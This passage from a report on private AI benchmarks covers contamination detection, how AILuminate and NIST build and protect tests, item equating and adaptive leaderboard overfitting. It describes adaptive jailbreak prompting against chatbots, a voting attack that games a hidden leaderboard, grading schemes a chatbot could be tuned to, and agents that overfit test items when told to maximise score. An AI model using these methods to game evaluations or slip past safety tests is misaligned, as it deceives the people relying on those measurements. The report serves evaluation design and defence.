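Bandi and colleagues rightly warn that these gaps are a reason to investigate, not direct evidence of contamination. For a model that passes 70% of tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.9 points, so a single gap of 5 points could easily be luck. Nineteen models have gaps in the same direction, but they all took the same tasks, so they would all score higher on the public half if the random split happened to put easier tasks there. An easier public half is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI's gaps are about twice as large as those of the open-source models. Exposure to the public tasks might explain that difference, but so might differences in how each developer's models connect to the tools.

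One way to separate these explanations is to compare scores on the public and private questions before the public ones are released. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this at Meta in *GIM*, using 820 reasoning problems, 615 to be released and 205 to be kept private. They tested 22 models in 47 configurations and estimated each configuration's ability separately from each set. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model showed a systematic advantage on the public set.

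The 0.97 correlation between scores on the public and private sets shows that the two sets measure nearly the same thing. It isn't evidence against contamination, because no model could have trained on either set. All 820 problems were private until Patel and colleagues had run the evaluation, and they used interfaces whose terms barred training on the questions. A high correlation wouldn't rule out contamination in future either, because it would stay at 0.97 if every model gained the same amount on the public set.

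The GIM data are more useful for showing how large gaps get without contamination. The median gap was 0.13 on a leaderboard that spans about 3, and one configuration in twenty had a gap of roughly 0.45 or more. Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose gap exceeds two standard errors. That rule is sensible, though about two of 47 clean configurations would exceed the threshold by chance.

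Better counter-evidence comes from a test that models had time to absorb. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and its 2025 questions became public in February of that year. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked whether models released afterwards did better on those questions than their general mathematical ability would predict. They used scores on an older benchmark, MATH-500, as the measure of general ability and fitted

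logit(AIME score) = *α* + *β* · logit(MATH-500 score) + *γ* · (1 if released after the competition, otherwise 0),

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Contamination should make *γ* positive. Across 90 models it was positive, but with a p-value of 0.15, meaning that a shift at least this large in either direction would turn up about 15% of the time if there were no real effect.

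Zhang and colleagues find no clear sign of score inflation but conclude that a modest amount remains possible. Their method could also miss some inflation, because MATH-500 was public before any of the 90 models came out. If newer models had absorbed more of it than older ones, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which would hide part of the inflation.

Most of the measured gaps are in single digits. That is probably too little to explain the large gains of recent years, but it is enough to reorder a leaderboard like MCP-Atlas, where the top three models were 4 points apart.

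### Why outsiders rarely get proof

The most convincing sign of contamination is a model that reproduces the test from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could see the task and the reference solution, and had up to 15 turns to vary its questions. Another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini gave details of both the fix and the wording when given only a task's identification number.

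Faulty test questions can also reveal that a model saw relevant material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The grading code for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task never clearly specified, so a programmer without prior knowledge of the solution would probably have failed. The model's reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around that time.

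Faulty items also lower scores, so an uncontaminated test can still be a bad one. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Most contaminated models won't recite test items, so researchers have developed subtler ways to detect contamination. Some of the methods Singh reviews use the probability that a model assigns to each word. If even the least predictable words in a test item get high probabilities, the model was probably trained on that item. Another method compares the probability of the items in their published order with their probability in random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the test file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of being more probable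 than all of 99 random shuffles. Such a result is close to proof of contamination, but the method works only if the model was trained on the items in their published order and the evaluator can see the probabilities, which many developers don't reveal.

An evaluator who can see only a model's answers can check for contamination by asking the same question many times. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, found that a contaminated model's answers to leaked questions cluster around a single path, while its answers to other questions spread out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that increasing the randomness of word choice cut heavily contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. But a model may also answer consistently because it knows the subject well.

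*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a check for leftover contamination that compares models whose training data end at different times. The weakness of this check is that newer models tend to be better anyway.

Even after an admission that the model saw the test, an evaluator wouldn't know how much this raised its score. A model that can recite a solution might have solved the problem without having seen it. To measure the effect, someone would need the same model trained without the test items, as in the planting experiments. For a commercial model, only the developer could make that version, and it would take another training run. Suppressing the memorised answers doesn't reliably reveal the true score either. Hou and colleagues showed that attempts to do this can push scores too low on some questions and leave them too high on others, so that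 the average looks right while the individual results are wrong.

If a model scores 67% on the public items and 60% on equally hard new ones, a testing body can use the 60% without proving what the developer trained on. It does have to show that the new items are equally hard and that the developer hasn't trained on close imitations of them.

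## How a private test is built, and which parts can be public

A testing body needs people to write, check and grade new test items, and any of those people could leak them. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, is a useful example because most of its method is public. MLCommons, a non-profit association with companies and academics on its board, released version 1.0 in December 2024. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 12,000 prompts that developers are not supposed to see. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons obtained the prompts and what it did to protect them.

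### From a definition to a locked set

The first step is to define what the test measures. AILuminate covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy, and MLCommons wrote a short rule for each. Under these rules, for example, a chatbot may describe money laundering but not help anyone do it. The prompts imitate two kinds of user. "Naive" users ask for something harmful outright, while "knowledgeable" ones add a pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher.

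The definition leaves out expert attackers, who adjust each attempt based on the model's last answer. PRISM Eval, a testing company, tried this in a preliminary study for MLCommons, and the effectiveness of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A fixed list of prompts can't adapt like this, even if its owner keeps it secret, so a good AILuminate grade is weak evidence that a chatbot would withstand a determined attacker.

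Next, the body commissions the items. MLCommons invited six organisations to make full proposals and chose three, which each wrote about a third of the prompts. The prompts had to be new, MLCommons owned them, and contracts barred the suppliers from licensing them to several customers. With three suppliers, a model that has learned one company's habits has an advantage on only about a third of the test, but staff at three companies have seen test items. Suppliers also had to disclose whether a language model had written or translated any part of a prompt. This matters because a writer who drafts an item with a commercial chatbot has shown it to the chatbot's developer.

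Other people then check the items. Fifteen volunteers each read 30 to 50 AILuminate prompts to judge whether they were realistic. That comes to at most 750 prompts, while the English set alone has 24,000. A test with right and wrong answers needs much more checking, ideally by having an expert solve each item without seeing the answer key. Without such checking, many items can be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were. Thorough checking exposes the items to more people, but the body can limit the damage by giving each of, say, 20 checkers a different twentieth of the set, so that one careless or dishonest checker can leak only 5% of it.

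After that, the body tries the items on people and models. If qualified people can't solve an item, it may be impossible or badly worded. Their scores also give the body a human level to compare models with. An item that weak models get right and the strongest get wrong probably has an error in its answer key, and an item that every model gets right doesn't help compare them. The body should use models that run on its own computers for these trials, so that it doesn't send the items to a developer before the test begins.

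AILuminate's prompts have no answer key, so judging the responses is the hard part. MLCommons collected several models' responses to practice prompts and hired two companies to label them. Three people marked each response as acceptable or not, and the majority decided. MLCommons used the labels to train an automatic evaluator, a group of language models that vote on each response. Using practice prompts made sense because the labeling did not require official ones. But people still rate a small share of responses to check the evaluator, and anyone who rates responses from an official run has to read official prompts.

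The body then splits the items into public examples, working items and a reserve. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 per hazard. The first is a practice set. Anyone can download 10% of it, and developers can request the rest. The second is the official set, which determines a chatbot's grade and stays confidential. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can swap into the official set, partly to check for overfitting.

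Because the split was random, the practice and official sets differ only by chance. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 12,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. A chatbot that fails 1% of practice prompts and 2% of official ones has almost certainly adapted to the practice set. But a practice set this similar to the official one is also ideal material for training a chatbot to pass the official test. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of a test raised the score on the other half by 20 points, which left no gap between the halves to reveal the training. A testing body could guard against this by having different people write part of the official set in a different style and giving developers no examples of that part.

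Storage is simpler. The body can encrypt the items, keep the reserve on a computer with no network connection and record who opens each file. The people who administer those computers can still read the items, so they could also leak them. MLCommons published a checklist of its own precautions, including some it had not taken, such as searching the web for copies of its prompts.

The prompts are most exposed when the test is run. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send every official prompt there. MLCommons listed this among the ways its benchmark could fail. A later pilot used AILuminate prompts to try out a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides data from the machine's operator.

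### Secret questions, public methods

If a testing body hides everything, outsiders cannot judge whether its test is any good. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that a test's content should be private, so that nobody can train on it, and its design public, so that other researchers can criticise it. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules, while the design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

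They compare five existing tests by this standard. Two are Chatbot Arena and the face recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The other three are the SAT, an American university entrance exam run by the College Board; SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the data company Scale AI; and HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University.

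| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret while in use | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades | Its security relies on test-takers' limited memory |
| NIST face tests | Secret, often even after the test | Published protocols and detailed reports | Outsiders know little about specific tasks |
| SEAL | Secret | Broad outline public | Scale AI also supplies training data to developers |
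| Chatbot Arena | New questions from users, with a fixed and public rating formula | Public | Developers can tailor models to the voting |
| HELM | Public, apart from some medical items | Public, covering 42 scenarios and 7 measures | Models can train on it |

None of the five fully matches the proposal, but the SAT and NIST come closest. Chatbot Arena is harder to classify than the comparison suggests. Truong and colleagues count its questions as private because users keep writing new ones, yet they also praise the site for releasing its prompts. The questions are new when a model first receives them, but developers whose models take part can collect them.

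Scoring rules are also hard to classify as public or secret. Truong and colleagues count them as content, which should be secret, but also list scoring criteria among the things a body should publish. MLCommons found a reasonable compromise for AILuminate. It publishes the formula that turns a chatbot's rate of harmful answers into a grade, but not which models make up the evaluator or how the evaluator combines their votes. If developers had the evaluator, they could build it into a chatbot and block every answer it would mark as harmful. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even if the evaluator missed many harmful answers.

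Because MLCommons keeps the evaluator secret, outsiders can't examine it to find out where it goes wrong. MLCommons considers the evaluator's mistakes the largest source of error in the grades. It tuned the evaluator to let few harmful answers through, which makes it flag many harmless ones. The resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade.

A public design is most useful when it includes evidence that the test predicts results outside the test. The College Board can compare students' SAT scores with their university grades. A body that tests for pathogen-making skills can't compare scores with real outcomes in this way, so it has to argue that its tasks resemble the real work, and other experts have to be able to read that argument. Parts of the design may still need to stay secret, because a detailed account of the steps where amateurs usually fail could help one of them succeed.

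### When a hidden scoring rule helps

Truong and colleagues also draw on economic theory to argue for secrecy. They summarise a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer rewards a worker for several tasks but hides how much each one counts. The worker knows only that the weights will be one of two possible sets, chosen at random.

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between making its model resist misuse in hacking and in biology. Each unit spent on biology adds 1 point to the biology score, but each unit spent on hacking adds 1.2 points to the hacking score, because the developer's staff know more about hacking. The testing body doesn't know this and announces that the two scores will count equally. The developer gets 6 points overall (half of 12) if it works only on hacking and 5.5 (half of 6 + 5) if it divides its effort evenly, so it ignores biology.

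Now suppose the body will toss a coin after the test to decide which score counts for 70% and which for 30%. The developer that works only on hacking gets either 8.4 or 3.6. The one that divides its effort gets 5.7 or 5.3. Specialising still gives the higher average, so a developer that cares only about its average will keep ignoring biology. But if the pass mark is 5, the specialist fails half the time and the other developer always passes. Ederer and colleagues found that hiding the weights can beat the best scheme with published weights when the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the judge about its own strengths.

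With only two areas, the body could get the same result openly by setting a pass mark for each. MLCommons does much the same by publishing a separate grade for every hazard. Secrecy becomes more useful when an ability has too many parts to mark separately. If a developer can't predict which hundred programs a flaw-finding test will use, it has to prepare its model for all kinds of program.

Randomness can also help when people change themselves to satisfy an automated judge. Truong and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Braverman and Garg that the best balance between accurate decisions and the burden of adapting to them requires some randomness in the judgment. A private test that draws new items for each run has this randomness, because the same model could get a different score the next day. But random scores also reward developers for trying again, as the 27 variants on Chatbot Arena showed,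 so a body that uses them has to limit attempts or publish every result.

A body can also leave part of its rule undecided. For example, it could announce that it will grade models on safety before it chooses the threshold for the top grade. Waiting removes the risk that staff will leak a threshold that is already fixed, or that developers will guess it. In work from 1998 that Truong and colleagues discuss, Bernheim and Whinston showed that when a contract can't cover some aspects of performance, it is often best to leave others open too.

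Other models that Truong and colleagues review favour openness. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) showed that hiding a rule can make its decisions less accurate, especially when the judge doesn't know what people think the rule is. If developers wrongly suspected that a biology test penalised any mention of viruses, they might train their models to refuse questions about vaccines. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that when people pool what they know to work out a hidden rule, some groups end up better placed to improve than others. On a fixed private test, a large developer with many past results would probably have the same advantage over a newcomer.

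Openness also works better when adapting to the rule is the same as improving. A developer that reads AILuminate's rule on money laundering and trains its chatbot to follow it makes the chatbot safer, whereas memorising the official prompts on the subject does not. This is a good reason to publish the rules and some examples while hiding the prompts, as MLCommons does. The theory is only loosely connected to AI testing, though, because it comes from work on contracts and automated decisions about people. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that the conclusions depend on each model's assumptions.

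### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST has run private tests of face recognition for at least 20 years. Its 2006 Face Recognition Vendor Test used photographs that developers had not seen, and the successor programme now runs continuously. In a 1:1 test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In a 1:N test, it searches a large collection for the person in a photograph.

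Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. A developer first signs an agreement and adapts its program to a published interface, so that NIST can run every entry the same way. The developer then runs the program on a few sample images, encrypts it and sends it in. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* sets out these steps. The program arrives already compiled, so NIST can run it without the source code. NIST repeats the run on the sample images to check that its output matches the developer's. It then measures the program's speed, runs the full test and publishes the results.

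The rules prevent most of the leaks described above. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that NIST provides no training images and forbids the software to learn from the photographs it processes. The software also may not contact any server. If NIST catches it trying, NIST will stop all of the developer's tests and delete the developer's reports. The photographs therefore stay at NIST, and developers learn only what NIST publishes about the results.

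A developer that could submit a new version every day could use even those results to tune its software to the hidden photographs. NIST accepts one submission every four months, partly to slow this down and partly to save computing time. At that rate, entering the 27 variants that Meta tried on Chatbot Arena would take more than eight years. Developers also can't hide a bad result. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), they can't enter anonymously, and they can withdraw without being mentioned in the report only until NIST receives the software. NIST then publishes everything under the developer's name. In return, it promises to use the software only for the agreed test and not to share it without permission.

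NIST also has data that would be very hard for anyone else to assemble. The main set in one 1:N test contained 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people (NIST, 2020). But another set of 2.5 million pictures came from the internet, and NIST acknowledged that it was "not truly" sequestered, since developers might have trained on the same pictures.

With so much data, NIST can study questions that a small benchmark can't answer. In 2019 it used more than 18 million images to test nearly 200 algorithms for differences between demographic groups, and found that most varied widely in accuracy across groups. The tests have also had errors. NIST (2021) reports adjusting earlier results after removing images that did not belong in the test sets. Developers could not have caught these errors because they had never seen the images.

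The programme is still changing. In September 2026, Singal reported new leaders and persistent demographic differences in the 1:1 results (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026). A month later, NIST announced that newcomers to the 1:N test must first reach a minimum accuracy on the 1:1 test (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026). This is a simple way to keep weak entries from using up computing time and exposing the larger test for little benefit.

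The arrangement depends on developers handing over their product. A face recognition company can send NIST a file that runs on an ordinary cluster of computers. Developers of the most capable AI models consider their weights among their most valuable secrets, and the models need much more expensive hardware to run.

### NIST's private tests for general models

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that extends private testing beyond face recognition. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and they learn how well leading models do that task. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others. NIST gets expert test material without commissioning it, although each data provider necessarily knows the content of its own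 test.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tasks, all of which combine images and text. In the first, with 641 trials, a model receives measurements from a quantum dot device, which traps single electrons, and estimates the probabilities that they show one dot, two or none. In the second, with 10,000 trials, it receives an image of a small region of a human genome and decides whether a list of genetic variants in that region is correct. In the third, with 3,000 trials, it decides whether three frames from a video show a public safety emergency.

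The evaluation period began in August 2026. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one entry, "Example Model 1", an openly available model from autumn 2025. Its average error rate on the genome task was 56%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. Its mean squared error on the quantum dot task was 0.27. If NIST averages over the three probabilities and each correct label names one state, a model that always answered "one third each" would do better, at 0.22. The model scored 0.07 on the video task, where lower is better, but that score isn't an error rate because it weights missed emergencies and false alarms differently. NIST does not appear to have published results for any other model by early December.

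NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases but has given no dates. In the first phase, it will accept very few additional tests and models while it works out how to deal with outside partners. The second will add more kinds of tasks, the third will add tests and models in large numbers, and the fourth will continue that growth. NIST wants AITE to eventually have hundreds of tests and be fully automated.

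These tasks are very different from tests of dangerous abilities. Each requires one judgment about a few images, whereas breaking into a computer network takes a long series of steps with tools. AITE is meant to compare models fairly on the same data, while a tester looking for danger has to work hard to bring out the most each model can do. Participation is voluntary, and a bad score means only that a model is bad at the task. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the first tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

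Security would also have to be tighter. NIST protects AITE's data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material that isn't classified, but some test items about biological or nuclear weapons would probably have to be classified. AITE is still useful preparation for harder tests, because NIST has to work out how to accept private data from one organisation and a model from another, and how to publish results without revealing the data.

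### Comparing scores when the items change

A private test needs new items from time to time, and they are never exactly as hard as the old ones. Exam boards deal with this by keeping some items, called anchors, in both the old and new versions of a test. If a new group of test-takers does better on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new items are harder than the ones they replaced.

Suppose version 1 of a test has 500 items, and an older model gets 70% of them right, including 70 of the 100 that will serve as anchors. Version 2 has the same 100 anchors and 400 new items. A newer model gets 80 of the anchors and 240 of the new items right, or 320 out of 500. The score on the anchors rose from 70% to 80%, but anyone who compared only the totals would see a fall from 70% to 64% and conclude that models had got worse.

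To put the versions on the same scale, the body can use the Rasch model from educational testing. In its simplest form, with all the items in a group equally hard, it assumes that

logit(share correct) = ability − difficulty,

where logit is the same stretching function as before, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The newer model's ability is the same on both groups of items, so the difference between its two logits is the difference in difficulty. This is logit(0.8) − logit(0.6), which is 1.39 − 0.41, or 0.98.

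The body can now convert scores between the two versions in either direction. The older model has a logit of 0.85 on the anchors, so its logit on the new items should be 0.85 − 0.98 = −0.13, or about 47% correct. Its total on version 2 would have been about 51%, well below the newer model's 64%. If a third model gets 75% of the new items right, its logit on them is 1.10. Adding 0.98 gives 2.08, which is equivalent to 89% on version 1.

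The 89% is a rough estimate, because with only 100 anchors and one model, the estimated difference in difficulty has a standard error of about 0.27. The third model's score could easily be anywhere from 86% to 91%. Testing more models on both groups of items would narrow the range. The body should also choose anchors that cover the same subjects as the whole test, because models may improve faster at some subjects than at others.

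Leaked anchors are a more serious problem, and anchors are the items most likely to leak because the body uses them most often. Suppose the newer model would have got 70 of the anchors right, but got 80 because it had seen some of them in training. The true difference in difficulty is logit(0.7) − logit(0.6), or 0.44. The third model's equivalent score on version 1 should be 82%, but the newer model's contamination raises the reported score to 89%, even if the third model has never seen an anchor.

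The body can avoid this by keeping an old model unchanged and testing it on both versions. A model whose weights no longer change can't learn leaked items, so any drop in its score must come from harder items or from chance. Similarly, when NIST acquires a new set of photographs, it runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on them.

MLCommons bases most of AILuminate's grades on a comparison with other models. It divides a chatbot's rate of harmful answers by that of a reference, and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good". If a chatbot fails 2% of prompts and the reference fails 2.5%, the ratio is 0.8. If harder prompts double both rates, the ratio and the grade stay the same. But the reference comes from the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights, and MLCommons expects it to improve. If a new reference failed only 1.25% of the original prompts, the unchanged chatbot's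 ratio would rise to 1.6 and its grade would drop to "Fair". The top grade, "Excellent", doesn't depend on the reference. It allows harmful answers to at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000, so harder prompts make it harder to earn.

The body needs lasting access to old models to rerun them, but developers often retire them. It can keep copies of open-weight models, but these tend to be weaker than the models it most needs to judge. If they fail all of the hardest new items, the body can't tell from their scores how hard those items are.

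## How a private test wears out with use

A private test can lose its value even if every question stays secret. Suppose a developer submits a model, learns that it scored 70%, makes a small change and submits it again, keeping the change only if the score goes up. Some of the changes it keeps improve the model, while others only suit these particular questions. After enough rounds, the developer has partly fitted the model to questions that nobody at the company has read.

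### Why the usual margin of error stops working

Suppose that developers have finished *k* models before a test of *n* items begins. For one model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the chance that its measured accuracy is more than *ε* from its true accuracy at no more than 2exp(−2*ε*²*n*). For *k* models, the chance that at least one is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

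*ε* = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*)).

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, all *k* measured accuracies are within *ε* of their true values. With 1,000 items and *δ* = 0.05, the margin *ε* is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 for a hundred and 7.3 for a thousand. The margin grows slowly as more models are tested because it depends on *k* only through a logarithm.

The formula assumes that nobody used the test items to choose the models. If a developer picks its next model in light of earlier scores on the same items, the assumption is false. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how badly the formula can then fail. Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Their attacker knows nothing about the subject and does the following:

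1. Submit *k* lists of random answers and note the scores.
2. Throw away every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining lists gave, and submit the result.

Each remaining list matches the answer key about 51.3% of the time on average, slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 100 random lists the final entry scores about 57%, and after 1,000 it scores about 71%. On new questions it would score 50%. Picking the best of the 1,000 lists, as a developer might pick its luckiest variant, would score only about 55%.

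The error from this attack grows like √(*k*/*n*), much faster than the √(ln *k*/*n*) for fixed models. Mild rounding doesn't prevent it, because Blum and Hardt's proof still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, about 3 points here. They also simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, run by the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The attack heavily inflated the attacker's score, although its answers to another 8,000 questions were no better than guesses.

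Perhaps without realising it, a developer that keeps combining whichever variants scored well is doing something similar to sending a testing body random answers, which no serious developer would do on purpose.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what developers learn from each submission. It works as follows:

1. The body chooses a step, say 2 points, and keeps a record of the best score so far, say 70%.
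2. It receives a new model and computes its score in private.
3. If the score beats the record by more than the step, the body rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it as the new record. A model that scores 74.3% gets 74%.
4. Otherwise the body repeats the old record. A model that scores 71% and one that scores 40% both get the answer "70%".

This defeats the voting attack because a random list rarely sets a record, and each new record makes the next one less likely. The attacker gets only a handful of useful lists, and their number grows roughly in proportion to ln *k*.

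Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the published record stays close to the true accuracy of the best model so far, however developers use the answers. The error is at most of order (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so this bound grows slowly with the number of submissions. But the bound is too wide to be useful for a test of ordinary size. With 1,000 items, 100 submissions and a step of 10 points, it is about 33 points at 95% confidence. The method works better in practice than this worst case suggests. On 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, a version that sets its own step produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle had.

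The Ladder suits a competition, where only the best entry matters, better than it suits a testing body. A testing body has to judge every model, including one that is worse than its predecessor, so it can't answer by repeating an earlier best score. The Ladder also gets weaker if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), which studied yes-or-no classification, found that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A testing body should therefore apply any limit to a whole company, including its subsidiaries.

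The reusable holdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, does give an answer for each model. It needs a second set of items that developers may see, such as a practice set. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The body sets a threshold for disagreement between the two sets, say 1 point, and a budget, say 10 corrections.
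2. It scores each new model on both sets and adds a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, the body reports the practice score. The developer could have worked out this number itself, so it learns only that the two sets agree.
4. If they differ by more, the body reports the private score with some noise added, deducts one from the budget and draws fresh noise for the threshold.
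5. When the budget reaches zero, the body stops answering and needs new items.

The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single private item, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with a large enough private set, every answer is within a chosen margin of the truth until the budget runs out. Developers whose practice scores are close to their private scores can submit almost without limit, because only larger gaps between the two use up the budget.

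The published formula, however, requires about 55 million items to keep answers within 5 points of the truth at 95% confidence, with 100 submissions and a budget of 10. The number actually needed is surely far smaller, but a body with 1,000 items can't rely on the proof's guarantee. It could still borrow the idea of telling developers only whether their practice and private scores agree.

### How much reuse has hurt in practice

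The best-known evidence that reusing a test does little harm comes from image classification. Researchers had tested classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10, which looks like severe overfitting.

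But the models kept almost the same order, and later models lost less than earlier ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test.

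Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it splits each competition's test items at random. Participants see their scores on one part throughout the competition and on the other part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Any overfitting usually inflated accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Most of the exceptions had faulty splits or very small test sets, one with just 90 items. The researchers suggested 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

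In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models and deliberately used the test to choose their training settings. With 30 settings to choose from, this raised average scores by between 0.1 and 2.8 points. Only 2 of 40 models changed rank when all of them had this advantage, but when only one model at a time had it, 18 of 40 overtook a higher-ranked one. A testing body should therefore give all developers the same number of attempts, even if each attempt adds little to a score.

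AI systems now do some of this tuning themselves. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, sometimes over several hundred rounds of scoring on the same hidden items. The agents showed no clear overfitting. The researchers think this is because successful strategies are simple. Other agents could usually match the results after reading a description of at most 32 tokens, too short to hold much detail about the test items. But when the researchers gave agents the items themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded models scored over 10% better on those items than on fresh ones.

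These results are reassuring about ordinary development, but ImageNet and Kaggle mostly gave participants a single score, whereas a testing body will probably want to report many, as AILuminate does with its 12 hazards. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of items needed for reliable results grows like ln *k* when there are only a few criteria, but like √*k* once the number of criteria reaches a certain multiple of ln *k*.

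They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted thousands of "routers", programs that randomly pick which of two existing models answers each question, then combined the promising ones by vote. In one version, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier router had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. In the other, it saw a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. With the detailed feedback, the final router ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. With only the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

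The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any testing body would allow. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. For a body that tests each developer a few times a year, leaked questions are probably a bigger danger than leaked scores. That would change if the body let developers' AI agents query the test automatically, because an agent can make thousands of submissions.

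### Rules for using a private test

The easiest protection is to limit submissions, as NIST does with its face recognition tests. The next easiest is to tell developers less about each result. Suppose one developer submits four models a year to a test of 1,000 items and learns only whether each passed. The first model doesn't depend on the test. The second can depend on the first pass-or-fail result, so it has two possible versions, the third has four, and the fourth has eight, which makes 15 possible models in all. With *k* = 15, the formula for fixed models gives a margin of 5.7 points, however the developer reacts to the results.

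If the body reports exact scores, each result can take 1,001 values instead of two. The number of possible models rises to about a billion, and the margin rises to 11 points. Developers won't exploit exact scores nearly that well, but reporting only pass or fail gives the body a guarantee that doesn't depend on how they behave. Under pass or fail, the body could set the pass mark at 86% to be confident that a model's true score is at least 80%.

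Bertran and colleagues found that agents told only whether each model beat the previous best did as well on fresh items as agents that saw exact scores, on all eight tasks. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin was 4.7 points or less. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same kind of counting to agents that use a benchmark to decide which changes to make to themselves.

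A developer whose model fails still needs to know what to fix. The body can give it detailed scores on practice items, where overfitting does less harm, and report only a single verdict from the private test.

Published verdicts give information to every developer, not just the one whose model was tested. If ten developers each submit four models, up to 40 verdicts can influence later models. The guaranteed margin is then 12.5 points with 1,000 items and 4 points with 10,000. To reveal less, the body could publish verdicts immediately but withhold exact scores until it has retired the items.

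The standards body should retire test items after a fixed period, or sooner if it finds signs of a leak. One sign is that a new model scores higher on the items in use than on reserve items, while an old, unchanged model scores the same on both. The body can then publish the retired items so that outsiders can check them for wrong answers and unfair questions. It should not reuse the published items. It may have to withhold any that would teach people to make a weapon, and it must also withhold any it uses as anchors.

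### How many new items a year

Hassabis suggested updating the tests quarterly. The work this takes depends mostly on how many items the body replaces each time. If it tests three fields (cybersecurity, biology and deception) with 1,000 items each, and replaces 25% of them each quarter so that each item lasts a year, it needs 3,000 new items a year.

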